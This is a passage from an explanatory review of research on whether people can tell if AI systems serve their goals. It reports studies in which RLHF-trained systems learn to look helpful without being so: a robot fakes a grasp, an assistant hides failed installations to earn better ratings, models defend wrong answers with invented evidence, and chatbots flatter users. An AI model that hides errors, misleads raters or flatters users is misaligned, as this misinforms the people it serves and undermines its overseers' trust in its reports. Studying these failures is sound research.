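One objection is that participants had little reason to be on guard. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary products, Jones and colleagues did not pay for correct answers, and the average book in Salvi and colleagues' catalog cost $7.40. Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes topics. Someone choosing a mortgage would probably read a chatbot's replies more closely.

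That person could also look things up. Both Salvi and colleagues and Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources, which prevented the checks a careful buyer would make first. Effort may also help. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, though by only about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on the questionnaire measuring this.

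Most participants were persuaded even though they had some warnings that ordinary users do not get. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in deception studies. Jones and colleagues mentioned deception in the consent form for their first experiment and told participants in the instructions that the adviser might not always be correct.

Being careful also helps less when people have little knowledge to check the advice against. Across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, false arguments were about 17 percentage points less successful than true ones with people who were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about 1 point less successful with people who were 50% confident. People often ask an AI system because they don't know the answer, which puts them closer to the less confident group.

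Over months of use, a person has more chances to notice that a system is steering them, but also more time to grow attached to it. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who received no feedback relied on the AI just as much in later discussions as in earlier ones. Five short discussions are weak evidence about a year of use, but feedback outside experiments is often slow and unclear too. For example, someone whose investments do badly after they follow a chatbot's advice may blame the market.

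The objection therefore casts more doubt on the detection rates than on the comparisons between groups. A detection rate of 10% or 20% for a cheap e-book is weak evidence of how many people would notice a chatbot steering them toward a bad mortgage. But people who received feedback had as little at stake as people who didn't, so low stakes cannot explain why only those who received it learned to distrust the AI that was always wrong. Higher stakes would probably most help people detect goals that a second opinion can expose, such as selling an overpriced loan. They would help less with a goal such as making the user dependent on the assistant, because the user has no price to compare and no correct answer to look up.

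## Whether users' approval is a sign of shared goals

In the last section's experiments, researchers told the systems to mislead people. A system can also learn to mislead people without being told to, because developers train chatbots partly on human ratings. A rating reflects what the rater believed about an answer, so a system can earn better ratings either by helping people more or by making its answers seem more helpful than they are.

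### How training on ratings works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught simulated robots and game-playing programs to do things that people can recognize more easily than define, such as a backflip. Chatbot developers later adopted the method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It repeats three steps:

1. People watch pairs of clips of the system's behavior and choose the one that better fits a short description of the task. In the original experiments, each clip lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to choose.
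2. A *reward model*, which is a separate neural network, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. In the basic formula, a clip that scores 1 point more than another should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points more should win 95%.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system so that its behavior gets higher scores from the reward model.

The reward model saves a lot of labor. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach the system a new behavior. For chatbots, people compare written answers instead of clips.

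The raters' impressions are the only check in these steps on whether the system did the task. The reward model learns the raters' mistakes along with their good judgments, and the third step favors whatever scores well for either reason. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the same research, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

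The raters misjudged what the robot was doing, but the robot didn't need to model their beliefs to mislead them. From that camera angle, a hand in front of the object scored as well as a real grasp. The researchers were able to fix the problem by adding visual cues to the picture only because they had noticed it.

### When raters see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this kind of training rewards when raters see only part of what a system does. In one example, an assistant installs a driver on a user's computer and can then try to install a second program, though the attempt may fail. The rater sees only a log, and the assistant can suppress error messages. A log that mentions only the driver could therefore mean either that the assistant stopped after installing the driver, or that it tried the second installation,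 failed and hid the error.

Suppose that a rater who sees such a log considers the two explanations equally likely. The log then looks worth the average of the two outcomes, which is −2 with the values that Lang and colleagues used in an experiment:

| What happened | Real value to the user | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Both installations worked | 11 | 11 |
| The assistant stopped after the driver | 1 | −2 |
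| The second installation failed and the log shows it | −4 | −4 |
| The second installation failed and the assistant hid it | −5 | −2 |

Hiding the failure makes the outcome worse for the user but earns a better rating than admitting it. Admitting it would earn the better rating only if the rater were more than 83% sure that such a log concealed a failure. If the second installation works half the time, an assistant that hides failures looks worth 4.5 on average but is worth 3, while one that shows them is worth 3.5 and is rated accurately. Training on these ratings would select the assistant that serves the user less well. This is worse than the case of the two cleaning robots, where an owner who saw only clean rooms had no reason to prefer either one.

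More suspicious raters would not solve the problem, because they also penalize an assistant that honestly stopped after installing the driver. Stopping is the best choice if the second installation is unlikely to work, but if raters are suspicious enough, the assistant gets better ratings for trying anyway and showing the failure. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, in which a system serves the user worse to avoid looking bad. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan next steps. They call the opposite problem, in which a system looks better than it is, *deceptive inflation*.

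Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these problems must be present if training on ratings leads to behavior that is not the best and the best behavior would not get the highest ratings. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that raters more reliably choose the option that looks better when the difference looks larger. Real raters follow this pattern less closely, but Lang and colleagues expect that this would not reduce the problems.

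The training algorithm can do better if it accounts for what raters will believe when they see each log. In four small tests, ordinary training never found the best behavior, while training that took the raters' beliefs into account found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. Using this method with real raters would first require finding out what they believe about the things they cannot see.

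### Approval and correctness measured together

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on ratings makes a language model more convincing without making it more correct. It used two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

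The researchers trained models for the first task using either a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments or one that had learned from general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they didn't have enough human judgments, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, much like the tests people wrote in a pilot study. Then 35 people experienced in reading and question answering judged the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer or program came from before or after the training.

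| Training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Simple program tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After the model was trained on judgments of arguments, people were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

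The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. Both the original and the trained models invented evidence, but the original model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. A trained model argued consistently and, in one case, supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, which the evaluator found persuasive. The programs written by the trained models were harder to read, so the students had to rely on tests they wrote themselves. One program passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

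When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the answers became more correct, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. But both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and three minutes is too short to read most of the passages properly. The exact rates would probably differ for a stronger model or a more patient reader.

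The experiment also measured people's beliefs about answers, not about the model's goals. A model that learns to write convincing arguments may not have convincing people as its goal, just as the CoinRun agent did not learn the goal its training rewarded. Wen and colleagues tried a method that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than guessing on the model they trained. The method may have been too weak, but the model may also have picked up persuasive habits without representing its answers as deceptive.

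### Chatbots that take the user's side

Raters may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. Training can then produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes answers less accurate or works against the user's interests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how a bias in people's comparisons can pass into the reward model and then grow in the trained model. The paper proposes changing the training to keep it from increasing the model's agreement with the user's position.

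Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest tests of how people respond when an AI system agrees with them about their own conduct, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

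In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues describe three experiments on how such answers affect people. In one, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Both versions of the chatbot used GPT-4o, but one was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other as unreasonable and unacceptable. People who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers about half a point higher for quality and were more willing to use it again.

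Cheng and colleagues asked people separately how much they trusted the chatbot's ability and its morality. The moral questions included whether it was genuine and had goodwill, so they come close to measuring whether people thought it was on their side. People trusted the endorsing chatbot more on both measures. But its instructions fixed its verdict before it received any details of the conflict. A user who took the verdict as a sign of considered support was therefore mistaken, even if the verdict happened to be right.

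It is harder to say whether the endorsing chatbot worked against users' goals. The forum had judged the cases in the other two experiments, but nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have been in the right. The researchers also did not measure whether each participant wanted comfort, which the endorsing chatbot may have given, or an outside view, which it did not give. Participants described the endorsing chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the other chatbot.

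The comparison exaggerates how much people like agreement, because the alternative was a chatbot that condemned them. People may have disliked being condemned without especially valuing flattery. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a neutral chatbot that presents several perspectives and, in some of its studies, a third chatbot that challenges the user.

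Experiments on political opinions offer a clearer test of whether people recognize a bias in their favor. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) explains that participants briefly discussed an issue such as gun control or immigration with a chatbot instructed either to affirm their view or to question it. People saw the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and the ones that questioned them as highly biased. They preferred the agreeable chatbots, which also made their opinions more extreme and more certain.

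Both chatbots were instructed to take a side, but people noticed the bias only when it went against them. Two friends with opposite views on gun control could each talk to the agreeable chatbot and conclude that it was fair. If they compared conversations, they would see that it had supported both of them. A single user can't make this comparison and may treat their own opinion as neutral.

In the third experiment, one-sided facts strengthened people's opinions the most, while validation added the most to their enjoyment of the conversation. Removing compliments from a chatbot might therefore make it less pleasant without making it much less misleading.

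### When people notice the flattery

People do not always trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Participants gave an initial answer, checked it with a chatbot and then gave a final answer. Half used the standard ChatGPT, and half used a version built to agree with whatever they said. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but could skip it for the others. With the standard version, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 with the agreeable version. Trust, as measured by a questionnaire, rose among people who used the standard version and fell among those who used the agreeable one.

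In Carro's task, someone who guesses a month and asks a chatbot to check it wants the right answer, so hearing the guess repeated doesn't help. In a conflict with a friend, there may be no answer to look up, and the user has a personal reason to hope for a particular verdict. Carro also compared the agreeable chatbot with a useful one, while Cheng and colleagues compared theirs with one that condemned the user.

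The flattery was also much easier to see in Carro's experiment. Carro describes it as highly exaggerated, and some participants attributed it to the prompt they had been told to enter or to the customized chatbot. Carro rejected 70 submissions, some because the chatbot had given accurate answers instead of agreeing. Excluding them kept the treatment consistent but removed conversations in which the flattery might have been harder to spot.

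Half the participants in each group learned the correct answer after each question. Among people with the agreeable chatbot, trust on the questionnaire fell reliably only in the half who learned the answers, so discovering errors probably explains part of the decline. Sixteen people who didn't learn the answers followed the agreeable chatbot throughout, so their behavior alone would have made them look like satisfied users. But 15 of them said it was unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them.

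People also recognize flattery more easily when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots directly for sycophancy, and the more sycophantic ones scored 2.32 standard deviations higher. In moral conversations, the more sycophantic chatbots averaged 4.36 for uncritical agreement, compared with 2.39 for the less sycophantic ones. So people can tell a very agreeable chatbot from a less agreeable one, but they may not think about the difference when rating an answer for quality.

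*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that novices working on technical problems largely failed to notice the effects of sycophancy. One thought the more sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because their own questions were not open-ended enough. Another rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it disagreed with their mistaken theory about a problem. A low rating from these users could therefore reflect a chatbot's correct disagreement with them.

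### Sycophancy in newer models

Most of these results come from models that are no longer current. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025, and Rathje and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-5 and versions of Claude and Gemini from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be less sycophantic, or sycophantic in ways that are harder to notice.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026), Naveed and Fain tested how often a model agreed with an opinion the user had stated when it was given different instructions. The model agreed 54.8% of the time when told to put accuracy first and 89.5% when told to be highly sycophantic. With neither instruction, it agreed 71.7% of the time, about halfway between the two.

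They also tested whether the model kept to correct answers when the user pushed back. Its accuracy was 81.9% when instructed to be accurate, 59.6% with no special instruction and 8.7% when instructed to be highly sycophantic. The model was much less sycophantic by default than when instructed to be, so exaggerated flattery like that in Carro's study is a poor guide to how easily people notice ordinary flattery. These figures do not establish how common sycophancy is among 2026 models, because models and their training differ.

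### How much a good rating should count

Approval is reasonable evidence that a system served a person's goal when they know what they wanted and can see the result. People who ask for a quick dinner recipe can judge the outcome they cared about if they rate it after eating, but people who rate an investment plan right after reading it can judge only how the plan looks. In Gabriel's terms, approval may show a person's revealed preference without showing what they would want if informed, or what is in their interests.

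Approval can even be a bad sign. Suppose a user thinks their assistant is 75% likely to be candid and 25% likely to say whatever pleases them, and shows it a business plan. If the plan is sound, both kinds of assistant praise it, so the user's approval does not help tell them apart.

If the plan is bad, the candid assistant says so, and the pleasing one praises it. Suppose that 60% of users would approve of the candid answer and 90% of the pleasing one. By Bayes' rule, a researcher who knows that the plan is bad but sees only the user's approval should multiply the odds that the assistant is candid by 60 ÷ 90. This lowers the odds from 3:1 to 2:1, and the probability from 75% to 67%. In this case, approval is evidence that the assistant is not candid, although the user probably feels more certain than before that it is on their side.

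A high satisfaction score, such as a high share of positive ratings in real conversations, therefore cannot be used as a measure of actual agreement. Training an AI system to raise that score makes the problem worse, as Hegemann and colleagues warned about their own scale.

A better test is to change what the system knows about the user's opinion and keep everything else the same. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* uses factual questions, each posed with and without a wrong answer that the user claims to believe. Errors that occur both times cancel out, so the difference in error rates shows how much the user's stated belief changed the answers. The person with the business plan could do something similar by presenting it once as their own and once, in a new conversation, as a rival's. If the assistant praises the plan when it is presented as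 the user's but finds serious flaws when it is presented as a rival's, the praise depended at least partly on who was said to have written it.

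## Surveys and studies of everyday use

Someone who uses a chatbot every day sees much more of it than most participants in the experiments so far, who usually used a system for a single session. But in everyday use, no researcher sets the system's goal, and few users write down their own. Most studies of everyday use therefore measure either how close a system's answers are to people's values or how people see the system, but not both. A small study of a chatbot that people texted for a month comes closest to measuring both.

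### A month of small talk and a portrait of the user

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested whether an AI system could work out people's values from casual conversation, and whether people would recognize themselves in the result. Twenty participants in their twenties texted a chatbot called Day, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Day was instructed to chat like a good friend, with no mention of values. Participants talked about their jobs, meals, games and families, and sent an average of 159 messages over about three and a half weeks.

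Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire that measures 19 values. They rated 57 statements about what matters to a person, such as being wealthy or caring for nature, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A language model then answered the same questionnaire on each participant's behalf, using only the chats, and gave a reason for every answer.

In a two-hour interview, participants compared two unlabeled charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one based on the model's. Fifteen of the 20 participants thought the chart from their own answers gave the better picture, and five preferred the model's. By the end of the study, 13 agreed that AI systems can understand human values, while seven agreed that AI systems can have them.

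The model's answers matched participants' own exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. The rank correlation between the two sets of value scores was about 0.58. These figures are better than chance, but by less than they may seem, because two people answering at random on a six-point scale would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time.

Participants' answers also cluster, which makes near matches easier. For the value of forming one's own ideas, 75% of the model's answers were within one point of the participant's, but kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.01. Most of these young participants probably rated independent thought highly, so the model could come close by giving everyone a high score. For humility, only 59% of answers were within one point, but kappa was 0.48, the highest for any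 of the values surveyed, which means the model was better at telling participants apart.

Yun and colleagues also had a language model answer five questions in each participant's voice, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society. One version drew on the participant's chats and another on their questionnaire scores. A third had random values, and a fourth was meant to be the participant's opposite. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them without knowing which version had written it. The average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, were 77 for the chats, 73 for the questionnaire, 51 for random values and 35 for the opposite.

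The score of 51 is a useful baseline. Some participants gave the random version middling ratings because its answers were pleasant and general enough to suit almost anyone. A chatbot could therefore seem to share some of a user's values without any information about that user. The ratings also depended partly on how an answer sounded, so familiar phrasing could raise the score of an opinion the participant did not hold.

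In the coorientation model's terms, the portrait is the system's estimate of the user's values, so an accurate portrait isn't evidence that the system shares them. Yun and colleagues warn that a chatbot could use its understanding of people to steer them. The study also doesn't establish whether the 13 convinced participants were right, even about being understood. They answered a question about AI systems and human values in general, and the paper does not report whether their portraits were more accurate than those of the other seven.

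### Whether the portrait or the self-report is right

Scoring the portrait against the questionnaire assumes that people described themselves correctly. When the two disagreed, participants and researchers looked for the reason. In each of these cases, from five different participants, the answers were three points apart:

| What matters to the person | Participant's answer | Model's answer | What lay behind the gap |
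|---|---|---|---|
| A secure and stable country | 5 | 2 | The subject had never come up in the chats |
| Caring for nature | 5 | 2 | The participant said she cared but did little about it |
| Being wealthy | 5 | 2 | The model's evidence included a cheap kebab lunch |
| Having power over what people do | 2 | 5 | The model took playful questioning of the chatbot for a wish to control others |
| Never being shamed | 3 | 6 | The model took shyness for concern about what others think |

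Several participants decided that the model was partly right about them. One realized that she had misread some of the questions. Another said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle, and that if she took the questionnaire again she would give stronger answers, closer to the model's. In cases like these, the portrait corrected a mistake in the self-report.

The case of the secure country is more worrying. Because the participant had not mentioned national security, the model assumed he was indifferent to it and wrote, in his voice, that he didn't really think about it. He began to agree after reading this. If researchers counted his agreement as evidence that the portrait was accurate, they would be crediting the model for a belief that its explanation had produced. The choice between unlabeled charts is better evidence because participants made it before they read the model's reasons.

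Internal consistency cannot settle the question either. The model's answers to the questionnaire's three statements for each value were about as consistent as people's own, with a median Cronbach's alpha of 0.78 for the model and 0.72 for people. But a model may wrongly treat a value as unimportant to someone who simply hasn't mentioned it, and repeating that error on all three statements would make its answers consistent.

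A person's own report of what they care about should count as correct unless they withdraw it for a reason that doesn't come from the model, such as having misread a statement. But neither the person nor the model has special authority on what the person will do. Researchers could offer the participant who cares about nature a chance to give part of her payment to a conservation charity, and see whether her own rating or the model's better predicted what she did.

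The model also tended to overestimate how much participants valued independence and to underestimate how much they valued tradition. The participants came from 15 cultural backgrounds, but the researchers recruited them through personal and professional networks, and many were students or recent graduates. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that few participants may have had traditional priorities. The portraits might be considerably worse for people who do.

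### Ten models and 50,116 Europeans

Researchers can measure actual agreement on a larger scale by giving language models a survey that many people have already answered. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with the 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel who took the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. The researchers chose 47 questions about values and opinions on subjects such as trust, climate change and equality between men and women. They asked each model every question 20 times and used its most common answer. The main results leave out eight questions that at least one model always refused to answer.

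The score for a question is 1 minus the gap between the person's answer and the model's, with the gap measured as a fraction of the scale. If a person rates the trustworthiness of most people at 4 out of 10 and a model rates it at 7, the score is about 0.7. The models' average scores across all questions and respondents ranged from 0.581, for GPT-5.5 and a version of Mistral Medium, to 0.745, for Claude Opus 4.7.

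The score measures how close a model's answers are to people's answers, so 0.745 does not mean that a model agrees with people on three quarters of the questions. If equal numbers of people chose each answer on a five-point scale, a model that always chose the middle would be 1.2 points away on average, out of a possible 4, and would score 0.70. Most of the ten models scored lower than that on the real survey. Mistral Large, which had the second-highest score at 0.708, tended to give middling answers, and its scores were lower for respondents with more extreme views.

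The differences between groups of people are more informative than the overall scores, because they remained stable when Wightman and colleagues repeatedly resampled the models' 20 answers, while the overall scores shifted. The models were closer to people with more money and education, to less religious people, and to people in Scandinavia and central Europe. Sweden had the highest average score, 0.09 above Bulgaria, which had the lowest. The widest gap for any single social characteristic was about 0.05, between Protestants and Muslims.

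To check whether differences in wealth, education and religion explained why some countries were closer to the models, the researchers reweighted the respondents to give every country a similar social makeup. The gaps between countries hardly changed. They then tried to predict each person's score from their country and 15 social characteristics, which together explained between 28% and 43% of the variation, depending on the model. Most of the variation was therefore among people from the same country with similar characteristics, so a given Bulgarian may well be closer to a model than a given Swede.

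The results also depend on which questions count as questions about values. When Wightman and colleagues kept only 21 questions about basic personal values, a person's country mattered much less for most of the models. People in two countries may care equally about fairness but disagree about whether employers should be fined for paying women less, so a model that matches both groups on fairness may not match both on fines.

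These results show what models say rather than what they choose, and they come only from English questions, each with one wording. Some of the questions are also strange to ask a language model, such as how much it resembles someone who looks for adventures and likes taking risks.

The study didn't have respondents predict the models' answers, so it cannot show who is mistaken. But it does suggest that if everyone assumed a chatbot shared their views, Bulgarians would be wrong by more than Swedes on average. A future survey could test this by asking people to guess a model's answers to questions they had just answered themselves.

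### Seeing a slant or an agenda

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had 24 language models answer questions on 30 political topics, and 10,007 Americans judged the answers for partisan slant without knowing which model had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports the results of 180,126 such ratings. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

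People who give a model the same rating for political lean can differ on whether it agrees with them. A Republican who sees a lean toward Democratic views probably thinks the model disagrees with them, while a Democrat who sees the same lean probably thinks it agrees. Party is still a rough guide, because a Democrat may oppose the party's position on gun control or immigration. The Perceived Value Alignment Scale would be a more direct measure, since users report whether the system's priorities match their own.

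Democrats saw the slant too, whereas people in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues considered a chatbot unbiased when it agreed with them. Unlike ordinary users, the Democrats in this survey compared answers from different models side by side, and the researchers asked them specifically about slant. People may be able to recognize a bias in their favor when they have something to compare it with.

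These ratings don't measure how slanted the models are. An accurate answer to a disputed factual question may look partisan to someone who believes otherwise, and an evasive answer may look neutral. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less of a left-leaning slant, especially Republicans, and were more satisfied. The instruction changed how the answers came across, but this result doesn't show whether a model with the same instruction would also choose different sources when preparing a briefing on immigration.

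People can also suspect a chatbot of having motives of its own. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 22 people who had talked with the chatbot Day for a month. Half felt that it had "its own agenda". They were right in a sense, because the researchers had programmed it with goals for its conversations. When the interviewers revealed these goals, along with the profiles and memories the system kept, all 22 people changed how they saw Day, but they still described it as if it wanted things.

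As with the hidden goals in the earlier experiments, the 11 who suspected an agenda did not necessarily identify the right one. Someone who wrongly thought Day was collecting data to sell would also count among them.

Suspicion of a company is different from suspicion of its chatbot. In the study of value portraits, 14 of the 20 participants said they did not feel uneasy about seeing their conversations analyzed, but 17 worried about companies using the technology to build profiles of people's values. When a survey asks whether an AI system acts in people's interests, some respondents may therefore answer about the chatbot and others about its owner. Asking about the two separately would avoid this.

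### What conversation records show

Surveys rely on what people notice and remember, whereas records of conversations show what they asked for and what they received. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation might weaken a person's own judgment:

- It could give the person false beliefs, for example by confirming that their colleagues are secretly conspiring against them.
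- It could replace their moral judgment, for example by declaring their partner "toxic" when they ask who is right.
- It could lead them to act against their values, for example by writing a message that they send without making it their own.

The third can happen to people who know the facts and what they care about. In one of the paper's examples, someone wants to protect a local forest but has little time, so they ask an AI to write their comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their position, they have acted against their own values even though their views have not changed.

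A small Claude model first filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest for each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

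These are mostly measures of what could happen, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does afterward. In some transcripts, though, users who had sent romantic messages drafted by Claude came back to say they regretted it. One typical remark was "It wasn't me." In 0.018% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted in a way they regretted, and in 0.048% they found signs that people had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Most people in the second group showed no regret and still held the belief. Both rates are probably too low, since many people who regret a message never tell the chatbot.

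The researchers also examined a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. For each of the three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Laboratory studies of flattery had already found that people can prefer answers that serve them badly, and these ratings suggest that something similar may happen in ordinary use.

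However, the result does not mean that users approved of being harmed. Someone who asks for a breakup message and sends it unchanged may be knowingly delegating a task they dislike. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings might reflect a real wish to defer to the AI. Other users may reply "perfect" when the message appears and regret sending it a day later. Asking users for a second rating after a week would help separate these cases.

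The risk ratings also have weaknesses. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose test on a four-level scale. A conversation that a person rated mild and the model rated moderate would count as agreement, even though only the model's rating would class it as risky. Users who click a rating button may also differ from those who don't. Among conversations that users had rated, the share classed as risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

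### A feed ranked for engagement

Researchers know more about what a social media feed optimizes for. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for at least two minutes. Internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed. If time spent shows what people want, the ranking served its users well.

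In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten posts that the ranking would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see more posts like each one.

Overall, users slightly preferred the posts that the ranking chose to those in a chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But for political posts, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. The political posts that the ranking chose expressed more anger and made readers angrier. A user who thought the ranked feed broadly suited them would therefore have been about right overall but wrong about politics.

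Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the posts the user said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility between political sides, but nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People's stated preferences, like their clicks, can therefore differ from what they would want on reflection. For example, someone who hopes to understand their political opponents might be disappointed by a feed that followed their own answers.

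The researchers had only about 20 posts per user to choose from, and about half of those came from the engagement ranking, so civil posts from the other side may have been scarce. The ranking also influenced the comparison feed, because people often follow accounts that it has shown them. The researchers did not ask users what they thought the ranking was designed to achieve, so the study shows where the feed departed from users' stated wishes but not whether they had noticed.

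## How well developers judge the systems they build

Developers can inspect training data, compare versions of a system and examine its internal activity, so they might judge its goals better than users do. Twitter's engineers, for example, could look up what their ranking rewarded, while people reading the feed had to guess. But this access helps most once developers know what to look for. Everyday work or outside testing revealed several recent problems after the developers' own tests had looked reassuring.

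### Writing a reward function by trial and error

People who write a reward function know exactly what it rewards, but they may not know what a system will do to earn the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on training self-driving cars with reinforcement learning. The researchers behind eight of them explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had written a weighted sum of features, then adjusted the weights or features by trial and error until the algorithm learned to drive to their satisfaction. Only one of the ten publications fully described its reward function and related settings, such as when a trip ends, so readers of the other nine could not check the design themselves.

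Suppose a developer's simulated car drives too slowly, and the developer raises the weight on speed in the reward function until the car keeps up with traffic. If the car was slow only because it had not practiced enough, a better-trained car with the same reward function would drive too fast. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* calls this reward overfitting, because the reward function is fitted to one learning algorithm or environment. It cites a 2023 study by Booth and colleagues, in which practitioners struggled to write good reward functions even for Hungry-Thirsty, a small simulated world in which an agent needs food and water.

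Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that a system should allow for its designer's mistakes by treating the reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. For example, the designer of a delivery robot might reward short trips and penalize crossing flower beds, with only streets and gardens in mind. If the robot comes to a frozen pond, its reward function includes no penalty for ice, so a robot that takes the function literally will cross if that is shorter. A robot that uses inverse reward design takes into account that the designer never had to consider ice, so it does not treat the missing penalty as a sign that crossing is acceptable, and if it is cautious, it goes around.

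Experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this approach can reduce harmful side effects. It also makes the designer's job easier, because the reward function only has to work in the situations the designer had in mind. But the robot has to be told which situations those were, and it will sometimes avoid things the designer would have been happy with.

### Comparing a reward function with a person's ranking

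Developers usually check a reward function by training a system on it and watching what the system does, which is slow and encourages overfitting. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient lets them check the function before any training by comparing a person's ranking of sequences of behavior with the function's ranking. The person who ranks and the person who writes the function can have different skills. For example, a driving instructor may be unable to write a reward function but can easily say which of two drives was better.

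*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* illustrates the rankings with a car that can complete its trip safely (worth 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A fourth option is a risky drive with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash. Its value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Suppose that an instructor would rather the car stayed parked:

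| Rank | Instructor | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe trip | Safe trip |
| 2 | Stay parked | Risky drive |
| 3 | Risky drive | Stay parked |
| 4 | Crash | Crash |

The coefficient compares the options two at a time. If *P* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, *Q* the number they put in opposite orders, *X* the number tied only under the reward function and *Y* the number tied only in the person's ranking, then:

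coefficient = (*P* − *Q*) ÷ √((*P* + *Q* + *X*) × (*P* + *Q* + *Y*))

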